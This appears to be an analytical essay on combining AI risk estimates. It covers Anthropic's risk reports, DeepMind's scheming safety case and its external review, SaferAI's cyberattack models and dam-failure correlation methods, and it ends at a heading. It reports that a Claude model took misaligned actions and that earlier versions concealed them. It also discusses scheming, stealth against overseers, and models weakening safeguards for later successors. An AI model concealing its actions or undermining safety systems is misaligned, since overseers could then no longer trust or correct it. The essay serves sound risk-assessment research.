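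Verbal ratings can also hide changes that a number would show. Between the two full reports, Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with limited release. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had seen earlier versions actively conceal what they did. It judged that this did not imply a "significantly elevated" risk. That may be correct, but it is compatible with a modest increase, and several modest increases could add up to a large one that no single assessment records.

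Anthropic retroactively raised February's rating for non-novel weapons from "very low" to "low" after discovering a fault in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers. Around 50,000 people had this access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic raised the rating even though it had later searched the stored conversations, examined 62 flagged ones that were not part of authorised testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

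February's rating was implicitly conditional on Anthropic's safeguards being in place. Anthropic counted filters among those safeguards, but some of the traffic was not filtered. An unconditional rating would have included the chance that a safeguard was off without anyone noticing, which was not remote for a control that had to work across many separate systems. After the correction, the ratings for misalignment and for non-novel weapons both rose, but neither went above "low", so February's statement that risks are low for each threat model would still have been accurate in August.

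## DeepMind's scheming safety case: pathways missing from the list

Anthropic argued against its eight pathways one at a time, so it had to claim that they represented nearly all of the risk. Google DeepMind tried to avoid needing such a claim by looking for abilities that a model would need on every pathway. Showing that a model lacks these abilities would rule out all the pathways, including any that nobody had thought of.

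Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the argument in 2025 and applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They hold that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and *stealth*, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. They ran eleven tests of awareness and five of stealth, and concluded that the model fell short. With this argument, DeepMind does not have to show that the model's aims are sound, which would be harder.

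Let S mean that the model has the required stealth, and A that it has the required awareness. If severe harm needs both, its probability can't exceed the smaller of P(S) and P(A). Suppose the tests leave a 2% chance of S and a 5% chance of A. The ceiling on severe harm is then 2%. If either ability were enough without the other, the ceiling would be the union bound, 7%. And if a model could cause severe harm with neither, the tests would set no ceiling at all on that part of the risk. In general,

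P(severe harm) ≤ min(P(S), P(A)) + P(severe harm from a model that lacks S or A).

The last term is the remainder for this argument. Better tests can't reduce it, because it covers models that the tests have correctly shown to lack an ability.

### What the external reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for harm of that kind. The six reviewers came from a team linked to the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, and each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They worked from public documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of developers who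 write their own safety cases.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. DeepMind's main claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", but most of the text is about harm through scheming. DeepMind set no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as research.

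DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. It gave no argument that these three were complete. The reviewers brainstormed pathways as a group and then worked out four in detail:

| Pathway | Does it need the two abilities? | Plausibility, in the reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safety systems in the course of routine work | Awareness probably, stealth generally not | Low to moderate, and rising |
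| Staff rely on AI so much that human oversight erodes | Neither | High without robust oversight |
| A misaligned model causes severe harm directly | Less of both than DeepMind assumes, because tools and context can supply part of them | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee's mistake lets a model cause severe harm | Neither, though both would help | Moderate without extra defences |

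The second and fourth pathways could lead to severe harm even if DeepMind's tests were perfect. DeepMind could fairly reply that neither is scheming, and Barrett and colleagues accept that it could narrow its claim to exclude them. But narrowing the claim wouldn't reduce the risk to the public, and it's not clear that any other DeepMind assessment would count these pathways. According to the reviewers, the company's safety framework covers misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment, but not combinations of the three, simple mistakes, or risks that emerge when many AI agents interact.

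The reviewers also dispute the premise behind the stealth requirement. DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers cite two accidents in response. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty code sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss is under half the reviewers' own threshold. Both accidents show that a large loss can happen without stealth, though not how well oversight works against someone trying to do harm. A total therefore has to include accidental catastrophes as well as deliberate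 ones.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one task, and the reviewers estimated that only about three were truly distinct. They judged the results to be moderate evidence about the model's performance on such tasks, but weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. Overall, they concluded that the case had important gaps for such a high-stakes decision, though they said the gaps reflect the state of the field and praised DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise. They did not claim that severe harm was likely or estimate the probability of the pathways they added. The review is good evidence that the remainder isn't zero, but it doesn't show how large it is.

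### Harm that needs two generations of models

Barrett and colleagues call the first two rows of the table *precursor pathways*. In these, the present model weakens safeguards and a more capable successor later causes harm that those safeguards would have stopped. The two halves of this compound scenario belong to assessments of different models, made at different times. The first assessment may correctly find that the present model causes no severe harm, and the second that the successor is safe with working safeguards, so neither includes the catastrophe.

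Suppose there is a 4% chance that the present model weakens the safeguards. Suppose also that the successor has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe if they are sound and a 5% chance if they are not. Its unconditional probability is

0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.392%,

nearly twice what a team would report if it took the safeguards for granted. A separate term for sabotage, like Anthropic's, could make up some of the difference. It would not cover the second row of the table, where the safeguards decay because people stop understanding the systems they oversee and no model does anything misaligned.

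The tests used on the successor may be among the weakened safeguards. The reviewers point out that DeepMind uses AI to help build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain later AI. If those tests have become too lenient, the successor's assessors have omitted a pathway, and their figures for the pathways they did list, such as the 2% for stealth above, are also too low.

Precursor pathways are harder to catch because DeepMind limits its case to the model's immediate successors within four months, while the reviewers think these pathways could take months or years to produce harm. The number of model pairs also grows quickly. A developer that releases five models in succession has assessed five systems, but those models form ten pairs of an earlier and a later model.

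### Subsystems first, then their interactions

*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, proposes a way to look for combinations. Developers first define the *macrosystem*, which is all the AI systems and supporting infrastructure they want to deploy. They then turn "won't cause a catastrophe" into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the server. Next, they justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't steal the weights. After that, they assess each subsystem individually and, finally, the interactions between subsystems.

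Listing the interactions can be a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues modelled DeepMind's deployed system as eleven components, including memory, access controls, safety monitors and the people who check outputs. These form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests examined only one component, the language model. Most of the combinations are probably harmless, but somebody has to choose which ones to study, and that list may also have gaps.

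The procedure finds a precursor pathway only if both models belong to the macrosystem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that Clymer and colleagues apply a safety case to a particular deployment window. A successor that doesn't exist yet falls outside that window, so an assessor could follow every step and still miss it. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover a system from early development until retirement, as they do in other industries. That would help, but a case that ends when one model retires can still omit what that model leaves behind for the next.

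### Complete, disjoint, or both

The idea that a list of scenarios ought to be complete is much older than AI safety. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its likelihood and consequences, and the risk is the full set of triplets. They required the set of scenarios to be complete and the scenarios to be disjoint, so that nothing counts twice. In 2001, Kaplan, Garrick and Yacov Haimes revised the definition to allow scenarios to overlap.

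Relaxing the no-overlap condition was the right choice for an upper bound, because overlaps can only make the sum too high, while missing pathways can make it too low. The total risk is at most the sum of the listed risks plus the risk from unlisted pathways, but engineers often leave out the unlisted risk. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026), for example, defines system risk as the sum of risks "across all considered scenarios". That is a reasonable working definition, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the total.

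An assessor can make any list complete by adding a final entry called "everything else". This helps because people can then argue about how probable that entry is, instead of about whether the list is complete, which nobody can settle.

Industries with far more experience than AI still struggle with coverage. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that Finland's nuclear regulator found that current scenario methods for a proposed waste repository may lack "comprehensiveness". AI developers have further to go. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

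A safety case doesn't fill this gap, because it is meant to support a conclusion, not map everything that could go wrong. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a warning by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that a logically compelling case can hide failures nobody has examined. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes a modest remedy. Developers add an explicit "completeness claim" wherever a step assumes they have identified every relevant case, so reviewers at least know where to look for missing ones. Developers also check that separate safety cases don't rest on incompatible assumptions.

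### Estimating the remainder

One way to find missing pathways is to have a second team draw up its own list. Barrett and colleagues recommend this to all reviewers. They see an advantage in doing it before reading the developer's account, since people who start from someone else's list tend to overlook what is missing. Their own brainstorming wasn't fully independent, because all six had already read DeepMind's paper.

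If two teams listed pathways independently, the overlap between their lists could be used to estimate roughly how many both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. Suppose one team lists eight pathways, another lists ten, and five appear on both lists. The second team found five of the first team's eight, so it seems to have found about five eighths of all pathways. If its ten pathways are five eighths of the total, the total is about sixteen. The two lists contain thirteen different pathways, so both teams missed about three.

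This calculation assumes that all pathways are equally easy to find and that the teams don't think alike. Both assumptions are doubtful, and if they are wrong, the estimate of how many pathways are missing is probably too low. People with similar training find the same obvious pathways and miss the same obscure ones, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. The calculation also estimates only the number of missing pathways, and those three could be trivial or carry most of the risk. A single credible addition from a second list proves that the first is incomplete, but the two lists could agree completely and still both be missing pathways.

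Incident records can include events that nobody had foreseen, and they can be used to estimate how often such surprises occur. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind as the share of recorded incidents that are the only one of their kind. If six of forty incidents are one-offs, that chance is about 15%. If the same held for catastrophes, and known kinds had a combined probability of 1%, new kinds would add 1% × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18%.

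There is little reason to think it holds for catastrophes. The records are mostly of small failures by weaker systems, and a much more capable model may be able to do harm in ways that weren't possible when those failures were recorded. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what already has. Even with an unlisted risk of 1% a year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe from it in ten years would be about 90%, so a clean record is weak evidence against such a risk. Incidents are more useful for refuting a claim that something can't happen, which is how the reviewers used CrowdStrike.

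Carpenter and his co-authors propose generating the missing scenarios. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The first group publishes the results and starts on another story. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism when the government asks them to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack.

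In their model, the total risk is the sum of three parts: events that have happened, events that people have imagined, and events that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history, and notices only a fraction π of the imagined events, underestimates the expected harm by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss.

A hypothetical catastrophe that occurs once in a thousand years and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.3 misses $70 million of that. Scenario writing recovers the missing amount by moving risk from the remainder to the list, so the listed sum rises although the danger is unchanged.

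Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the risk from pathways nobody has imagined remains unmeasured. They also mention that analysts who have speculated a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what is left. Successive rounds of scenario writing may add less and less risk because little remains, or because the writers are running out of ideas, so extrapolating from the decline can underestimate the remainder. If three rounds add 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.08%, and later rounds shrink at the same rate, those later rounds would add only about 0.05% in total, even if the unimagined risk were much larger.

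Very specific stories are also hard to add up. The probability that a particular bomb goes off on a particular street corner at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday is practically zero, and the probabilities of a thousand such stories would still add up to almost nothing. Each story therefore has to stand for a defined class of similar events. Carpenter and his colleagues say that these classes must ultimately not overlap if their probabilities are to be added, though an upper bound on the total requires only that the classes together cover every possibility.

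Since none of these methods gives a firm upper bound, an assessor who wants a ceiling on the total must use judgement to set a figure for the remainder. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, come close to this by calling for "ample buffer" for unknown unknowns. Their framework also directs assessors to search systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, which should leave less for the buffer to cover.

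A buffer for unlisted pathways is easier to defend if the assessor records how much of it each newly found pathway uses. Suppose the listed pathways add up to 1% and the buffer is another 1%, for a ceiling of 2%. If a reviewer finds a new pathway and estimates it at 0.4%, the assessor moves 0.4 percentage points from the buffer to the list, and the ceiling stays at 2%. If two more reviews find pathways estimated at 0.5% and 0.3%, the new pathways total 1.2%. On these estimates, the original buffer was too small even if no other pathways are missing, and the assessor has to raise the ceiling.

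## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack: scenarios chosen as examples

A list of pathways can also be incomplete on purpose. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in detail to estimate how much AI adds to the cost of cybercrime. They used the nine as examples because the field is too large to model completely. Their results are in dollars a year, which makes them easier to add than ratings such as "low", but the sum would leave out every attack that the nine examples don't represent.

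The team, led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, sorted attacks by attacker, target and method. It used five levels of attacker, from hobbyists to the best national cyber units, and four groups of targets. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, it favoured combinations that have been common in the past. It dropped those that seemed unrealistic, that AI would hardly help, or that closely resembled another scenario.

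| | Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment |
| 2 | One to three criminals | Smaller organisations with valuable data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
| 3 | One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Stealing passwords to sell |
| 4 | About ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
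| 5 | About ten professionals | Small and medium firms | Ransomware |
| 6 | About ten professionals | Large firms | Ransomware |
| 7 | Leading cyber institution | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage causing local blackouts |
| 8 | Leading cyber institution | Major electricity utility | Sabotage cutting power to about a million customers |
| 9 | Top national cyber unit | Large weapons contractor | Theft of designs |

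### From attack steps to a dollar figure

Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attacker groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the cost of a successful attack. To estimate the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It has fourteen broad steps, called tactics, such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

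Scenario 5 has eleven such tactics, and the attackers must succeed at all of them. Experts estimate the probability of success at each tactic, given success at the one before. Multiplying these conditional probabilities doesn't assume that the tactics are independent.

The team first estimated the risk without AI. In scenario 5, the attackers encrypt a firm's files, steal its data and demand a ransom. Crime reports, industry surveys and a good deal of judgement led to these best guesses:

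10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The scenario is so narrow that only about ten groups fit it. The team started with about 700 ransomware groups. It assumed that 200 of them have around ten members, that 40% of those attack firms of the right size, and that 40% of the groups attacking such firms both encrypt and steal data. About 29% of these break in through a software flaw, as the scenario requires.

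To add the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve every task up to a given level of difficulty. The experts were asked how likely each attack step would be to succeed and how many groups would take part if attackers had such an AI.

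Nine human experts answered questions about scenario 5 in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Each expert had to answer fifty questions, because there were ten factors and five tasks per benchmark. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. The team also ran these simulated experts on scenario 5 for comparison.

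The simulation fits a probability curve to each estimate. It then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of possible annual losses. For scenario 5, with the best AI of late 2025 and estimates from simulated experts, the 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. The most likely value is $103 million. With an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks in the study, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million.

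The $103 million and the $102 million baseline were calculated differently, so their closeness does not show that AI added almost nothing. The baseline is a product of best guesses, and the most likely value of a product can be very different from the product of the most likely values. For late-2025 AI, the most likely values for the separate steps multiply to about 11%, while the most likely simulated chance of success is 1.6%. Multiplying the most likely value of every factor, as the team did for the baseline, gives about $260 million. Murray and colleagues themselves call it statistically unsound to combine most likely values this way.

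Late-2025 AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, large-firm ransomware and espionage. One explanation for the decreases is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The decreases may also be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. On scenario 5, the human experts predicted a much larger increase than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

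### Why the sum of nine examples is not a ceiling

Some of the conditions for adding are in place. The nine models use a common unit and a common period, and expected losses add even when the attacks depend on one another. But this applies only to averages. In scenario 5, the most likely ransom cost of $19.6 million and the most likely recovery cost of $76.6 million add to about $96 million, while the most likely total is $103 million. (Percentiles don't generally add either.)

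The multiples in the team's main comparison can't be added, because each compares a scenario with its own baseline. A larger multiple can also mean a smaller increase in dollars: tripling a $10 million scenario adds $20 million, while a 10% rise in a $1 billion scenario adds $100 million.

The larger problem is that the nine scenarios cover only five of the twenty possible pairings of five attacker levels with four target groups. None covers the target group made up of transport and emergency services. Many of the missing pairings are unrealistic today, but AI could change that. For example, hobbyists can't usually attack power stations. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has difficulty with such cases. If an attack never happens today, its baseline frequency is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. They also say that entirely new kinds of attack would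 need a different approach. Those are probably the attacks that matter most to someone worried about catastrophe.

If the nine figures were correct averages and didn't overlap, their sum would be a lower limit on the expected cost of cybercrime, because the omitted attacks can only add to that cost. It would not be an upper limit. The $102 million for scenario 5 is less than a thousandth of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which the team estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars. The sum isn't a lower limit on the cost AI adds, because AI could reduce losses in some of the omitted scenarios, as it did in two of the nine.

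The team chose its scenarios by judgement, so even if they are called "representative", a reader can't tell from the selection how much of the field each one stands for. A pollster can draw conclusions about a whole country from a thousand people because each person had a known chance of selection.

The team doesn't claim to have measured total cyber risk. It says that people deciding whether to release an AI system would want to know the system's effect on that total, but that it often had to narrow a scenario to make the estimates more accurate. Covering more of the risk with the same accuracy would take many more models. The companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is less consistent. It describes the method as designed to "exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios", but later requires only that the models represent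 "a sufficiently large part of the risk space". The second aim is more realistic, but someone still has to estimate the risk from the scenarios left out.

### From an example to a class

The team did scale up one result as a check. The ten groups in scenario 5 would receive about $20 million a year in ransoms. By the team's count, these groups include about 100 of the roughly 3,000 people who carry out ransomware attacks. If all 3,000 earned the same amount, ransoms would total $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported a total of $813 million for 2024.

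That is a fairly good match for such a rough calculation. But the comparison covers only ransomware, and it tests only the ransoms, while recovery costs make up four fifths of the estimated loss per attack.

To get a total for all cyberattacks, an assessor would have to do something similar for the whole field. As with the catastrophe stories that underwriters price, each example would stand for a class, and the classes would have to cover everything. The assessor would then have to estimate how many attacks each class contains and what they cost on average, counting failed attacks. The numbers in this table are invented:

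| Class | Modelled example | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 2,000 attacks × $50,000 = $100 million | 60,000 attacks × $40,000 = $2.4 billion |
| Payment fraud | 5,000 attacks × $2,000 = $10 million | 1,000,000 attacks × $1,500 = $1.5 billion |
| Sabotage of infrastructure | 2 attacks × $20 million = $40 million | 10 attacks × $30 million = $300 million |
| All other attacks | Not modelled | $800 million, by judgement |
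| Sum | $150 million | $5 billion |

The whole field costs 33 times as much as the examples. Most of the difference comes from the number of attacks, which the detailed models of the examples don't provide. The last row makes the set of classes complete, but the accuracy of its figure depends on the judgement used to estimate it.

The estimate for a class of attacks also depends on their average cost. Applying the sabotage example's $20 million to every attack in its class would give $200 million, which is a third too low. A typical example is especially misleading when a few attacks do most of the damage. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the typical cost is $1 million but the average is about $11 million. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to follow this sort of pattern, and doubt that experts can account for it by intuition. An assessor who wants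 a ceiling should therefore use a cost at least as high as the class average, even if it looks pessimistic for most attacks.

Building enough models would take a long time. Matching the team's seven initial broad attack methods with the twenty pairings of attacker and target would give 140 combinations. Many would be empty or unimportant, but others would contain several different attacks, as the narrowing from 700 groups to ten suggests. Human estimates for one scenario take weeks or months, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also describes a shortage of people who know both AI development and a particular field of risk.

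Simulated experts would make it feasible to build many more models. The workshop report cites evidence that their estimates of cyber risk can be coherent and point in a plausible direction. That may be enough for deciding which threats to study first, but a ceiling also must not be too low. In scenario 5, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were often lower, by up to 70%. These errors multiply, so if the number of groups, the attacks per group and the cost per attack were each estimated at half their correct values, the expected loss would be an eighth of its correct value. The bias may also differ between tasks. For example, *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate panels of simulated experts, cites an earlier study in which such a panel's scenario ratings had a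 positive bias and correlated only moderately with human ratings.

### Attacks that could count twice

The criminals in scenario 3 steal passwords and sell them. Most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the passwords, so the team included the cost of the resulting ransomware attacks in this scenario. These attacks don't overlap with scenarios 5 and 6, in which the attackers break in through software flaws. But if an assessor widened scenario 5 to cover all ransomware attacks on small firms, it would include attacks that use bought passwords, and their cost would be counted twice. Widening scenario 3 to cover every use of stolen passwords would make it overlap with the data theft in scenario 2.

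Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models into a chain, so that the password sellers' output feeds into the ransomware model. The assessor could then record each loss once, at the end of the chain.

Scenarios that share attackers can also make a sum too high. Suppose a ransomware group attacks both small and large firms. If the model for each type of firm includes 200 attacks a year by this group, the sum includes 400. The team estimates that a group of ten people could manage about 150. The team has to divide the group's attacks between the two models, which won't happen automatically if it estimates each one separately.

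Shared victims are harder to account for. A firm hit twice in one month may have to rebuild its systems only once, so adding two full recovery costs would overstate the loss. But if attacks hit many firms at once and there are too few specialists to help, each recovery could cost more than it does in either model.

As with sabotage, the models need the same rule for deciding which year a loss belongs to, since passwords stolen in December may lead to an attack in January. Which rule they use makes little difference when crime is steady, but it could matter if AI is making crime grow quickly.

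### Asking for the total directly

Some critics would skip the separate steps and ask experts to estimate how much damage a new AI system will cause in a year, after showing them everything known about it. They prefer this mainly because important effects don't belong to any one step. If attacks become very profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and as losses rise, defenders will spend more on security. An expert can consider all of this when estimating the total damage, whereas the nine models keep defences fixed and treat the number of attacks and the cost of each as separate inputs.

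*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, from the same organisation, makes the related criticism that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect the dependence between event probabilities. As with Anthropic's formula for expected harm, multiplying separate averages can give the wrong answer when the quantities are dependent. Suppose it is equally likely that five groups cause $0.5 million of damage each or that fifteen cause $1.5 million each. Multiplying the average number of groups by the average damage per group gives $10 million, but the correct expected loss is $12.5 million.

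The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier for experts to think about. When the question is broad, two experts may be imagining different attacks without realising it, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. Splitting an attack into steps also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. The critics answer that experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the model doesn't show this disagreement. The modellers accept that they don't know whether better answers to the narrow questions still give a better result once multiplied together. They would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to calibrate the detailed ones.

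The direct question has an advantage for estimating a total because its answer can include attacks nobody has listed. That answer is still an estimate, not a ceiling, and is hard to check. Using both methods would at least show how far apart their results are. If experts expected AI to add $4 billion a year to cybercrime losses and the modelled classes accounted for only $1 billion, either the classes would be incomplete, their estimates too low, or the experts too pessimistic.

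## Dams in earthquakes: several failures from one cause

Adding up the nine cyberattack models gives too low a figure for all cybercrime, because they leave out most attacks. For dams in earthquakes, adding up the ways a dam can fail tends to give too high a figure, because one earthquake can cause several failures of the same dam and the sum counts that disaster once for each failure. American dam engineers have a correction for this, but part of it depends on a condition that AI threats may not meet.

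The correction comes from *Combining and Portraying Risks* (2019), the Bureau of Reclamation's chapter in a risk manual it shares with the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Bureau is a federal agency that owns and operates dams. Engineers list a dam's potential *failure modes*, which correspond to pathways, estimate the probability of each, and then combine the probabilities.

### Three failure modes and one earthquake

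In the chapter's first example, a dam faces shaking so strong that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year. Engineers have separately estimated how likely each of three failure modes would be in that earthquake:

- A block of the concrete section slides on its foundation: 0.3.
- An arm that supports a spillway gate buckles: 0.1.
- The soil under the earth embankment liquefies, so the crest sinks and water flows over it: 0.2.

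The three totals from the first section then look like this:

| How the failures relate, given the earthquake | Probability that the dam fails in the earthquake | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 0.3 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Independence | 0.496 | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Disjoint | 0.6 | 6 in 10,000 |

The bureau puts the true figure between 0.3 and 0.496, and treats the sum of 0.6 as an approximation that is about 20% too high. Engineers often use the top of the range unless they know how strongly the failures are correlated. The range is narrow when one failure mode is much more likely than the others. For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.01 and 0.01 give a range of 0.3 to 0.314.

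According to the bureau, the error from adding the probabilities is at most about 5% when they sum to less than 0.1, and about 60% when they sum to 1. These percentages compare the sum with the total calculated by assuming independence. The true total may be much lower than either of those figures.

### When 0.496 is a safe upper limit

The bureau's range applies only when failures are positively correlated, meaning that one failure makes the others more likely. If no two of the three modes could occur together, 0.6 would be exact and 0.496 would be about a sixth too low.

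A dam's failure modes can exclude one another. Water escaping through one failure lowers the reservoir and takes pressure off the rest of the structure. The bureau describes a similar effect between levees, where a breach upstream might reduce the load on a levee downstream. Engineers can also define the modes so that they don't overlap. If each team counts only the earthquakes in which its mode is the first to breach the dam, no earthquake is counted twice and the sum is exact.

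Even positive correlation between every pair of modes doesn't guarantee the 0.496. Suppose each pair occurs together exactly as often as independence implies, which is 3%, 6% and 2% of the time. All three would then occur together 0.6% of the time if they were fully independent, but these pair figures allow up to 2%. In that case the total is

0.6 − 0.03 − 0.06 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.51.

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) gives the general formula for this worst case. If the pair figures were very slightly higher, every pair would be positively correlated and the total would still be above 0.496.

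A stronger form of positive dependence does guarantee it. Put the modes in some order. If surviving the earlier ones never makes the dam less likely to survive the next, then

P(survives all three) ≥ 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504,

and the probability of failure is at most 0.496.

A shared cause often produces this kind of dependence. Suppose a dam has two failure modes, and each has an 80% chance of occurring in the stronger half of earthquakes in some range and a 20% chance in the weaker half. Each mode then has an average probability of 50%. If the modes are independent at each strength, both occur in ½ × 64% + ½ × 4% = 34% of earthquakes, whereas multiplying the averages would give 25%. The probability that at least one occurs is therefore 66%, not 75%. Engineers remove much of this effect by dividing earthquakes into several ranges of strength and estimating the failure probabilities for each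 range.

An AI system's capability could affect several threats at once, as an earthquake's strength affects several dams. If a model is more capable than its developer believes, several kinds of misuse become more likely together. But attackers with limited money have to choose between methods, so attempting one kind of misuse makes them less likely to attempt another. A developer would need evidence about which effect is stronger before using the independence formula as an upper bound on the total probability.

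### Correcting for the shared cause

The earthquake in the second example is much rarer, occurring about once in 50,000 years. If it happens, the probability that liquefaction breaches the dam is 0.5, and the probability that sliding does is 0.9. These add to 1.4, but a probability can't exceed 1. The Bureau of Reclamation points out that the estimates are still valid. A sum above 1 only means that the two failures must sometimes happen together.

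The correction has four steps:

1. Calculate the overlap within the earthquake. If the failures are independent once the earthquake has happened, it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
2. Calculate the uncorrected probability per year: (0.5 + 0.9)/50,000 = 1.4/50,000.
3. Subtract the overlap: (0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45)/50,000 = 0.95/50,000.
4. Compare the two results: 1 − 0.95/1.4 = 32%, so the correction lowers the total by about a third.

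Engineers have to calculate the overlap, the chance that both failures happen, on the condition that the earthquake occurs, as in the first step. The yearly probabilities of the two failures are 1 and 1.8 in 100,000. Multiplying them, as if the failures were independent, would give an overlap of 1.8 in ten billion. The overlap in step 3 is 9 in a million, 50,000 times as large. The first section showed that the sum and the independence formula nearly agree for small probabilities, but that agreement is no evidence that the true overlap is small, because both leave out the shared cause.

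The bureau considers the two failures independent given the earthquake because their mechanisms are completely different. Both might still depend on how full the reservoir is or how long the shaking lasts, but that makes little difference here. Their probabilities in the same earthquake, 0.5 and 0.9, add up to 1.4, so the failures must overlap by at least 0.4. The total is therefore between 0.9/50,000 and 1/50,000, whatever the dependence. Independence makes the overlap 0.45, so only 0.05 of the correction relies on that assumption.

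Engineers don't always report the correction. They usually plot dam risks on a logarithmic scale, where a change of 32% is small, and the bureau advises them to consider whether the correction would affect any decision. If they do report it, they normally change only the total, because the estimates for the separate modes are already correct.

The bureau also describes a method by Hill and colleagues that scales down each mode's probability so that the figures add up to the corrected total. In the first example, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 become 0.248, 0.083 and 0.165, which add up to 0.496. Each scaled figure is the mode's share of the total rather than its probability, so it can fall merely because another mode has become more likely.

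A shared cause can also affect many dams at once. *Current State-of-Practice in Dam Safety Risk Assessment* (DeNeale, Baecher and colleagues, 2019) describes a storm in October 2015 that destroyed 49 state-regulated dams in South Carolina. States reported 173 dam failures nationwide between January 2005 and June 2013, or about twenty a year, so this one storm caused more than two years' worth. Adding the yearly failure probabilities of all dams gives the right expected number of failures even when they cluster like this, but it doesn't show that emergency services may have to deal with dozens in one week.

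### Deaths when both failures happen

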